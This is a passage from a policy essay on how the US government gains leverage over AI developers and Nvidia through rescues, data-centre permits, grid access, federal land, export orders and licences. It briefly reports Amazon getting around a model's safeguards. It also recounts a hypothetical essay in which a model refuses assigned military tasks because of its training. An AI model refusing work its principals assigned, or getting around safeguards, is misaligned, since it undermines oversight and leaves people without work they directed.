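The counterargument is that a crash would also make the government depend more on the companies. AI firms make up about 3.6% of the economy, according to Townhall, and their finances are closely linked. Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 transactions since 2023 that combined roughly $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt with $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. He also puts Nvidia's maximum exposure on guarantees at $118 billion. If OpenAI stopped paying rent, the losses would spread to Nvidia, landlords and the funds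 that lent to them. The AI Now Institute argues that large technology companies hedge their risks partly by tying their futures to a national strategy of dominance and government investment.

The government's hold over a developer that needs a rescue depends on how widespread the failure is. Sacks was right that rivals could replace one failed developer, so officials could credibly threaten to refuse a rescue. But in an isolated failure a private buyer would probably appear first, as Microsoft did with its offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023. In a general crash there might be no private buyers, but the government might also be unwilling to let every developer fail. Its hold would be strongest when a single large developer is failing and its rivals are too short of cash to buy it.

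The AIG rescue complicates this reply, though. Officials believed they could not let AIG fail, yet they took a 79.9% stake and dismissed its chief executive. They needed the insurer to keep paying its debts, which did not require them to protect its shareholders or managers. The banks on the other side of its contracts were paid in full. Nvidia, Oracle and the private lenders would be in the banks' position in a rescue of OpenAI, and could expect good terms. The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors, would be in a much weaker position. A government might well get the foundation to cede power over releases while paying the creditors in full.

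A developer does differ from an insurer or a carmaker in what it could lose during the bargaining. General Motors' factories stayed in place while officials negotiated, but AI researchers can leave for a rival in a week. If a government imposed terms the researchers disliked, it could be left with the weights of an ageing model and a lease on 8 gigawatts of computing power.

A promise never to rescue companies could strengthen or weaken the government's leverage. A believable promise makes companies more careful and would strengthen officials' position if they later decided to negotiate. But if Congress kept the promise strictly, it would give up rescues, which have historically given the government the most control for its money. The promise would be harder to believe if the government already owned shares in the companies. Townhall's opinion column *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case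 for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) asks whether a government that owned part of a company would let it fail.

Nvidia's troubles in November were a small test of how this administration treats a company it values when that company is in difficulty. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12 over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value within days, and that its board said on November 17 that it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, who reinstated him by November 23. *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes the economist Robert Reich as saying that Huang and Nvidia had "officially been deemed too big to fail".

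The government changed a decision about who runs Nvidia without spending anything or holding shares. That is more than it has visibly achieved at Intel. But Trump used his influence to restore the management that investors wanted, and Nvidia made no public concession in return. He regards the industry as an engine of the stock market, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and Common Dreams notes that he owned Nvidia shares. Afterwards he talked about taking a federal stake in the company. Bessent objected that Nvidia did not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). For the same reason, the government would have trouble getting much from Nvidia in return for aid.

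A rescue would also give the government an interest in the developer's sales, because the developer would repay the loan by selling its models. Officials who had lent OpenAI $50 billion might dislike a six-month delay for safety testing as much as a private creditor would. The General Motors loans raised no such conflict, because officials wanted the company to sell as many cars as it could. If Congress wanted a rescue to slow or limit a developer, it would have to write that purpose into the loan and accept that the government might not be repaid in full.

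## Do land, permits and electricity give governments a stronger hold as investment grows?

The Department of Energy lost its hold over Tesla when the company repaid its loan. Control over land, water and electricity might last longer, because a developer cannot move a data centre. If so, private spending could strengthen governments' hold over developers, since each new building gives its owner more to lose in that location.

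### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon made an argument of this kind in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies and the countries that host them. He called it the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe how it unfolds:

1. Before investing, the company can choose among several countries and has skills that the host lacks. The host has to offer inducements, so the first bargain favours the company.
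2. The company builds something it cannot move, such as a mine, which the host can then hold hostage.
3. The host comes to think worse of the deal, especially if the project earns far more than anyone expected and the profits go abroad. Local firms learn the business, so the host needs the company less.
4. The host changes the terms by raising taxes, adding conditions or seizing the assets.

In Emerson's terms, a company depends more on the host once it has sunk its money there, and the host depends less on the company as local rivals grow.

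Some companies protected themselves even during the nationalisations of the early 1970s, which seemed to prove Vernon right. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott won nearly full compensation because it had built alliances in Chile and abroad, while Anaconda, which had no Chilean allies, got nothing. Foreign oil companies later defeated Canada's National Energy Program by moving their rigs abroad, cancelling new investment and enlisting Washington's help.

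Factories fit the theory less well than mines. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power explained how host governments treated them, but manufacturers did not steadily lose that power as mining companies had. Eden and colleagues suggest this is because a factory is usually smaller than a mine and easier to move, its owner's know-how is harder to copy, and a company that keeps bringing new investment keeps the host wanting more. They also cite a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, which found that the government's position was strongest when the companies were seeking to enter the country, and that the companies' position improved once they had ties to local suppliers and dealers.

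### Is a data centre a mine or a factory?

A data centre's building, grid connection and power contract are fixed in place, but its owner can remove the chips. If Alphabet's third-quarter spending is typical, about 65% of the money goes into equipment that an owner could move, but only to another building with enough power, and such buildings are scarce.

Chips also lose value while they sit unused. At the $62 billion per gigawatt implied by estimates for OpenAI's Ohio campus, the 65% that goes to equipment is about $40 billion. Spread over Alphabet's six-year life for servers, that is about $560 million a month. If a government stopped a finished, fully equipped gigawatt from switching on, the owner would lose more than twice as much in a month as Anthropic's Pentagon agreement could have paid over two years. The loss would be much smaller if the pause came before the chips arrived.

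Short-lived chips also mean that AI developers need permission more often. A mine can produce for decades under one set of permits, while an AI developer trying to keep up with its rivals needs new sites every year or two, so officials get repeated chances to set terms. But local governments hope to win the next project, so they are reluctant to treat the last one harshly.

The company with the fixed assets is often not the developer. Oracle supplies OpenAI's computing in Abilene, Texas, and SB Energy is building the Ohio campus. A government that changed the terms there would affect the landlord and its lenders first, then OpenAI through its 20 years of rent and Nvidia through its lease guarantees. Google and Meta own many of their data centres and would bear the cost directly.

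### Who controls what

No single government controls everything a data centre needs.

| What the project needs | Who decides | What they have mostly asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoning and local tax relief | Cities and counties | Payments, limits on noise, distance from homes |
| Air and water permits | Mainly state agencies, often under federal law | Limits on pollution and water use |
| Grid connection and retail rates | Utilities, grid operators and state commissions | Payment for new lines, deposits, agreement to cut use in a shortage |
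| Access to interstate transmission | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Faster studies, protection for other customers |
| Federal land | Departments of Energy, Defense and the Interior | New power supply, private financing |

### The pause in Texas

Texas has tested these powers on the largest scale. About a quarter of planned American AI construction is there, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Its main grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction.

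By August 2026 companies had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to connect more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the highest demand the grid had ever met. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reports that on August 3 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection. ERCOT paused its first group study of large projects the same day. It also stopped giving data centres that use 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. On September 21 Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

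The permit pause lasted eight weeks. The agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, before the audit's findings were due on December 10. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, cites a Politico report that the first permit after the pause appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at Starbase. An environmental group reported that the agency had mailed preliminary approvals during the pause for three gas-fired power projects meant for data centres. Abbott's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved.

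The grid pause has lasted longer. As of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A company can therefore get a permit to build and still have no electricity from the grid.

The size of the queue exaggerates how much investment the state held up, because some of the projects were never likely to be built. In June the chairman of the state's utility commission said that much of the requested demand would not come. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first study and gave provisional top priority to 204 projects totalling 66 gigawatts.

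According to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, Abbott told the environmental agency to approve only audited data centres that followed his directives. He wanted them to pay for their own grid connections, report their water use and limit noise. None of the reported directives concerns which AI models the data centres would train.

Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott on November 3, wants a longer halt. She has promised to stop all new approvals after taking office on January 19 until the legislature passes protections for residents. Her demands include union labour, no secrecy agreements and proof that households will not pay for the companies' electricity. She told CNN that the state would have laws to protect Texans, according to The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026). She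 also said Musk's companies could have a good relationship with Texas, but on her administration's terms.

Hinojosa does not think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Vernon expected companies that had already built to be the most vulnerable, but in Texas they seem to be the safest, and applicants face the new terms. American courts protect property and existing permits far better than Chilean law protected Anaconda, which helps explain the difference. Work at Abilene appears to have continued. Epoch AI estimates that the campus's last two buildings came online around November 1, though Oracle has not confirmed it.

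Existing sites are only partly protected. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, makes large new users accept disconnection during grid emergencies. A bill filed on November 12, with a majority of the state Senate as joint authors, would set rules on cooling, water reporting and tax relief from September 2027. If legislators withdrew tax relief that developers had relied on when they built data centres, they would be doing roughly what Vernon described.

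### Local refusals

Cities and counties can stop a project more easily than a state can, but they can also lose it to a neighbour. In August 2025 St Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres after residents objected to a project near the wells that supply the city. The same month, Tucson's council refused to annex the site of another large project. The developer changed the cooling design to use less water and continued the project outside the city limits.

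Memphis shows how a finished building can put pressure on regulators. xAI ran gas turbines at its Colossus data centre before it had an air permit. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. The department could have refused, but it would then have had to shut down equipment already running at one of the area's largest investments.

### Washington's attempt to speed connections

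The federal government has mostly used its powers to help data centres connect to the grid. The National Law Review reports that in October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to speed up these connections. FERC had never claimed authority over connecting retail customers, which states regulate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

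On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. The order did not go as far as the administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026). States kept control over the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell electricity and where projects go (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions*, 2026).

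FERC enforced that boundary against PJM, which runs the grid from Chicago to much of the East Coast. PJM wanted new large users to bring their own power supply or accept being cut off first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9 because it intruded on the states' authority, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that PJM kept a registry of large users, but that state officials will decide who loses power first.

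PJM tried again on November 16 with a plan to study new power plants and large users together in a single 12-month process. It expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), which compares the six operators' proposals, reports that a data centre could connect sooner if it agreed to reduce its use within five minutes of an order, and that one failure would suspend the service for 120 days and a second would end it.

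The other proposals deal mainly with deposits, exit fees and guarantees. In the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central states, a large user could owe part of the cost of new lines for up to 40 years. Vernon worried about hosts that take advantage of a company's sunk investment. Here the utility's investment is the one at risk, because a transmission line built for one data centre cannot be moved if the customer leaves. Much of the new regulation protects other customers from that loss, which leaves less room to ask a company for other concessions.

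### Federal land

The federal government can bargain more freely when it owns the site. OpenAI plans to lease a campus at the Department of Energy's former uranium plant at Portsmouth, in Pike County, Ohio. Steffen (2026), in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*, reports that federal officials promoted the project in October as needing no public money. It would have 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power. Forster (2026), in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, found that the campus also uses private land and needs a state permit, so the federal government is only one of several governments involved.

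In July the department announced a similar $100 billion project on its land at Paducah, Kentucky (Tamborrino, 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*). Brookfield will build a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and NextEra will supply gas plants and batteries. The published terms emphasise jobs, a dedicated power supply and low water use (Kimani, 2026, *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub*).

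Joe Biden's administration had intended to ask for more. His executive order of January 14, 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for federal sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. Where the law allowed and the two secretaries agreed, applicants would have to describe the frontier training they planned to do there and submit plans for protecting the site and its information. The leases would carry further obligations, according to a White House fact sheet preserved by the American Presidency Project.

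These lease terms seem to be the closest any American offer of land or permits has come to covering the training of models. A training plan would have given officials advance information but not, by itself, a veto. No company appears to have signed such a lease before Donald Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025.

Trump's replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), offers federal land and faster environmental reviews but sets no conditions on models. A project can qualify by committing $500 million in capital spending or adding more than 100 megawatts of demand. For environmental reviews, the order also presumes that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not give the government substantial control over the project. This presumption is meant to avoid lengthy reviews, but it also shows that the administration sought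 little control.

### Why permits stop short of models

Emerson thought that dependence in one area could produce concessions in another, unless law or custom prevented it. American permitting law mostly prevents this. A state agency can refuse an air permit because of pollution, but no air-quality law lets it refuse because a developer has not tested a model for dangerous abilities. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), which concerned a demand for public access along a beach, the Supreme Court held that a condition on a building permit must relate to the harm that could justify refusing the permit. The Court later applied the rule to demands for money. The rule might not cover a demand for safety testing, but the agency would still have to explain how a model's behaviour relates to the agency's job.

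The government has more freedom to set terms as a landlord than as a regulator. Judge Lin accepted that it has more discretion when managing its own contracts than when regulating private dealings, and leasing land resembles managing a contract. A federal lease could plausibly require security standards for model weights, or outside testing of models trained on the site. Applying those terms to models trained elsewhere would be harder, and a developer that disliked the terms could build on private land.

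Congress could change this by, for example, making federal approval of any data centre above a certain size depend on a safety plan for the models trained there. But members have mostly tried to speed up projects or protect household electricity bills, which matter more to most voters.

### How companies can avoid the terms

States and cities compete for projects in what Eden and colleagues call "locational tournaments". On November 18, for example, Pike County's commissioners approved non-binding terms with SB Energy. The company would pay up to $300 million upfront and up to $1.5 billion in place of property taxes, in exchange for a complete tax exemption for the buildings, according to Tackett (2026), in *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*. The county's lawyer thinks the package may be the biggest in Ohio's history. Together, the two payments would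 be less than 0.4% of the lowest estimate of the campus's cost. Sales taxes would add at least $150 million a year.

This competition weakens if voters in many places turn against data centres at once. Hinojosa's victory suggests that opposing them can help win a state that had welcomed the industry. But in an article summarised in Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait*, the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive expect companies to keep finding favourable rules, because states regulate electricity in very different ways.

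Companies can also avoid the grid by generating their own power. Kern reports that Chevron is building a gas plant with no grid connection to supply Microsoft in Texas, and finds that the projects going ahead tend to have their own power and a customer. An off-grid plant avoids a long wait for connection and most of FERC's influence, but it still needs fuel and an air permit, so the state environmental agency becomes more important. PJM also wants to limit how much on-site generation a large customer can subtract from its use of the grid.

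Developers can also build abroad. In April 2026 OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project, citing high electricity prices and uncertain regulation, and said it would resume when conditions were right. The project was to begin with 8,000 chips and grow to 31,000. Britain had little to bargain with, because OpenAI could do without a site of that size. The threat to leave is weaker against the United States, which has far more sites and controls chip exports through licences. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) reported that Musk wrote after the Texas election that data centres in space looked attractive. Nobody has yet built one in space large enough to replace a Texas campus.

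### Leverage over buildings, and over speed

Governments can influence where developers build, who pays for the power lines and how much water developers use. They can also use access to electricity to influence how fast developers obtain computing power. Texas has held up new grid connections for nearly four months without spending money on grants or shares. If Pilz and colleagues are right that the leading supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, a few state officials could delay a frontier training run by refusing to connect one site.

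The power to delay permits or grid connections is poorly suited to governing AI models. A delay affects a hospital's software as much as a dangerous training run, and it does nothing about models that developers have already trained. Officials who approve connections know how many megawatts a site will use, but not what the developer will do with them. A government that wanted to slow all AI development could still use delays, but it would have to stop projects in many states at once, and the present administration wants to speed development up.

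PJM's registry may be more useful to AI regulators than the power to refuse connections. It covers sites that use 50 megawatts or more, so it could help officials find where developers are most likely to train large models. Officials would still need separate legal authority to ask what happens at those sites.

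## Can orders, licences and threats replace money?

State officials in Texas used their control over permits and the grid to delay buildings. In 2026 the federal government used its powers on AI models directly. On June 12 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all customers worldwide, at almost no cost to the Treasury.

Four kinds of law give Washington most of this power. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from a company and put government orders ahead of its other customers' orders, though the government still pays for what it orders. Under export control law, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends a sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner inside the United States. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency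 over a foreign threat block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Antitrust law lets officials ask a court to break up a company. Because these laws forbid or compel, their force does not depend on the size of the budget, but they do require staff. In 2025 a staff shortage at the Commerce bureau that writes export rules helped delay a planned restriction on Nvidia's chips, according to KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025).

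### Two releases that the government held back

Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order required the company to stop all use by foreign nationals, including its own employees. The government acted after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to CNN. Anthropic called the methods simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses, but it complied. It disabled the models for Americans too, probably because it could not quickly identify its foreign users.

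Two weeks later the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the order entirely. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones.

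No other American official seems to have come so close to having a say over a developer's releases. But a promise to work with officials does not give them a veto, and the published terms mention no penalty for breaking it. The government also asked for something Anthropic was inclined to give. In February the company had refused to remove two limits on the military's use of Claude, but the extra precautions it had to accept in June fitted its own view of what Mythos could do.

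Amazon, which partly owns Anthropic, played a part in the episode. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become something like regulators of AI, because developers train and run models on the cloud companies' machines. If so, the cloud companies' spending could give the government better information about developers, provided that the cloud companies choose to share it.

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still restricted. The government asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners and to share their names. OpenAI agreed and announced the limited release on June 26. According to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, Bloomberg counted 20 partners with access through Amazon's cloud. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Sam Altman told staff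 the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

Officials made no public threat. The executive order that Trump had signed earlier that month only invited developers to give officials early access to new models. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of access process becoming "the long-term default" and said it had agreed because this was the best route to a broad release within weeks. The company, which had just seen a rival lose its best products overnight, seems to have judged that refusing would delay the model for longer.

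Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. A fight with the government would have been awkward to explain to investors. Private capital frees a developer from needing the state's money, but it can make the developer more sensitive to the state's threats, because investors react to them.

### The accord of September 29

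Three months later the White House obtained safety promises from several companies at once. Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he now prefers for AI. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes at length, describes four layers of control:

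- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the auditors' reports.

The auditors report to the company's directors, so the accord gives the government no information and no power to stop a release. It is not legally enforceable, although it includes a suggestion that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was considering a committee of ten to oversee AI safety.

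The published accounts mention no threat against companies that stayed out and no reward for those that signed. When asked why the rules were not tougher, Trump said the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Yet Amodei and Altman had both been calling for government guardrails. They may have wanted rules that would bind their rivals or that they could help to write, so their support doesn't prove they would have accepted strict ones. Still, the government could have gone much further before the companies resisted, and a lack of money can't explain why it didn't.

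### What a licence for Nvidia was worth

The government has used export licences on Nvidia to raise revenue. It set its share of Chinese sales at 15% for the H20 in August 2025 and at 25% for the more powerful H200 that December. Nvidia had weakened the H20 to comply with American rules. Trump kept the ban on Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*.

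Huang described the bargaining to members of Congress on December 1, 2026. Trump asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25%. "I accepted that," Huang said, according to the transcript quoted in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). He said Nvidia would "of course comply" with the same fee on Blackwell chips. The threat was that Nvidia would get no licence. Huang put the Chinese market at about $100 billion a year, so three-quarters of the revenue from even a small part of it was worth having.

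The sums from chip export licences have been modest. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies. At about $15,000 each, a price implied by HotHardware's figures, those chips would sell for $8.7 billion in total, of which the government would take about $2.2 billion. Even at twice that price, it would take less than half of what it put into Intel.

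Even that assumes Nvidia delivers every chip, and so far it has delivered few. When it received its first small licence in February, it did not know whether China would let the chips in, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found deliveries still negligible in July. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. Beijing supports domestic chipmakers and decides on imports case by case, which makes an American licence worth less to Nvidia and so lowers the price Washington can charge for it.

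The law also limits the sale of export licences. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. This probably explains why, under the February licence, the chips pass through the United States for inspection and are charged a 25% duty there.

Washington relaxed a security restriction on Nvidia in return for a payment, when it could have asked for something else, such as help in tracing where the company's chips go. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected in 2025 that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". His objection also matters for control over developers, because officials can't keep using a restriction to restrain anyone once they have given it up for money.

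### Restoring Nvidia's chief executive

When Trump and JD Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang as CEO in November 2026, they offered reassurance. The directors wanted to know that the government did not consider Huang a security risk after his affair with a suspected Chinese agent. According to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, officials told the directors that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation, and the directors asked to hear this from the attorney general himself. The two sides also discussed the wording of Trump's public statement, which would welcome the decision and tell Nvidia to cooperate with continuing inquiries into chip smuggling.

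"The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterwards, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Trump may be taking too much credit. Before the weekend of calls, the directors had already begun signalling to the White House that they were serious about bringing Huang back, and the collapsing share price gave them their own reasons to do so. None of the accounts reports a threat, but the directors knew that the same government grants Nvidia's export licences and was investigating the diversion of its chips.

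The government also made a concession by accepting Huang's return despite a security warning. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had written a classified memorandum earlier in the year warning about Huang's relationship with the woman. Allies of Rubio and of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CBS News that both men had private concerns about Huang's return. Trump overrode them partly because he feared what a collapse in Nvidia's value would do to the economy, so he was responding to the company's power as much as using his own. Nvidia's shares rose by 31% on the day the board reinstated Huang, which added roughly $950 billion to its value and helped end a seven-day fall in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

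### Why governments hold back

Two works published in 1977 describe this kind of power, which political scientists call structural power. In *Politics and Markets*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom pointed out that private companies in a market economy decide how much to invest, where to build and whom to hire. Voters blame the government when those decisions produce unemployment, but officials cannot order companies to invest. They have to offer inducements, so business gets a hearing that no other interest group gets. Fred Block, a sociologist, made a similar argument in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Officials need a growing economy for tax revenue and public support, so they avoid policies that damage business confidence. This can happen without companies conspiring or even lobbying, because each one responds to its own prospects.

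Block allowed for exceptions in major wars and deep depressions, when governments can impose reforms that business would otherwise have prevented. In a major war, government spending keeps the economy going, so officials have less reason to fear a fall in private investment. In a deep depression, confidence has already collapsed. On this view, a fall in AI investment that made OpenAI need a lender would also remove one of the government's main reasons for treating the industry gently.

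The theory predicts that large private AI investment makes governments less willing to press developers, whatever happens to their financial leverage. The investment is large enough to matter. Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related spending accounted for about 38% of real US growth in the first nine months of 2025. Some economists dispute this because much of the equipment is imported, which does not add to US output, and because some of the workers and money would otherwise have been used elsewhere.

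By a rough calculation, the effect on growth in 2026 is smaller but still substantial. The four hyperscalers plan to spend about $320 billion more than in 2025, or 1% of GDP. If half of the increase goes on imports and foreign sites, the rest adds about half a percentage point to American growth, before adjusting for higher chip prices. The economy usually grows by two or three per cent a year. The stock market is more exposed to AI. By late 2025 ten companies, most of them heavily involved in AI, made up about 40% of the S&P 500's value.

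Trump has behaved much as the theory predicts when a measure would affect the whole industry. In September he refused calls to slow AI development and signed an accord that left companies to police themselves. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that Trump considered the breakup in 2025 but dropped the idea after aides told him it would be difficult and he learned that new competitors would need years to catch up.

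His own explanation is rivalry with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing of the accord. A president who believed that might refuse to slow AI even if AI added nothing to growth, so the refusal alone is poor evidence of structural power. But rivalry does not easily explain his decision to let Chinese companies buy H200s. Officials answer that the sales keep China dependent on American chips. The payments, and Huang's lobbying over a market he valued highly, suggest that commercial reasons also mattered.

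Structural power has not always protected companies. In early April 2025 the administration paused a planned restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip. A source told NPR that this followed Nvidia's promise of new investment in American data centres. If the promise won a reprieve, it was brief, since the administration stopped H20 sales later that month. It agreed to reverse course only in July, days after Huang pressed his case in the Oval Office, according to The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. The order against Anthropic's models is the clearest example, since it hit one of the country's most valuable companies and lasted 18 days.

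The difference seems to be how broadly a measure applies. Suspending two models did very little harm to the economy because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's. Customers have no such substitute for Nvidia, which controlled more than 90% of the market for AI chips in 2025. Officials can press one replaceable developer with little economic harm, but slowing every developer would put AI investment at risk.

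### Limits of coercion

Courts can undo an order. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court made him return them. Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic show that this can still happen. The risk depends on which law officials use. The export control law of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the statute that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it has fewer grounds than Anthropic had against the Pentagon. Export controls are therefore more dependable than most of the government's tools, but they apply only where there is a foreign connection. A developer that could verify its users' nationality might obey the next export control order and keep serving Americans.

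An employee who dislikes an order can also leave. In the 2026 essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked at a frontier laboratory, imagines a struggle over control. The government forces a developer to supply its current model, which is out of date within a year. It asks for the next one and finds that the model refuses certain military tasks because of its training. It then compels the company to train a version without the refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, three or four senior researchers resign, and reorganisation slows everyone else. Investors lower their valuation of the company, customers gradually leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

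The essay, a thought experiment with invented details, suggests that the mere threat of government involvement could start to deprive a laboratory of money. That prediction has fared badly. Anthropic has since faced a Pentagon blacklisting and an export order, and it raised $107.3 billion in November. But the government never forced Anthropic to retrain a model, and the injunction stopped the harshest measures early, so the later steps of the scenario remain untested.

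The distinction between stopping work and directing it is more convincing. In June, officials could describe what they wanted from Anthropic in one sentence, and anyone could see whether the models were off. They could not write an equally clear order for a more capable and more obedient model, because even its developers do not know in advance how a training run will turn out. According to The Cairo Review, China has found the same difficulty. Beijing can compel its companies far more easily than Washington can, but a laboratory that loses its best researchers or answers mainly to officials could fall behind, so the government mostly steers its companies and leaves them in private hands.

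How serious this limit is depends on the government's aim. If the Pentagon wants better weapons, it needs researchers to do their best work, and no order can secure that. A government worried about dangerous models may need only to stop or delay a release. It will care much less if the developer slows down, but it would care if the research moved elsewhere. The Cairo Review warns that each expansion of Washington's power over releases makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to users who fear a sudden cut-off.

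jhallard also expects the staff's protection to weaken. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can resist pressure because they can walk out. If AI takes over much of the research, it may come to depend on 15 executives, and governments know how to put pressure on executives.

### Threats that officials never carry out

Counting orders understates what coercion achieves, because a company that expects to lose will usually give way before an order is issued. During the bank rescue of October 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called in the heads of nine large American banks and asked them all to take government capital, though some said they did not need it. Officials warned that if a bank refused, its regulator might later order it to raise capital on worse terms. All nine agreed that day. In a 2014 article, the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke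 contrasted this with Britain, where HSBC stayed out of the government's scheme. HSBC earned most of its money abroad, while the American banks depended on the American market and its regulators.

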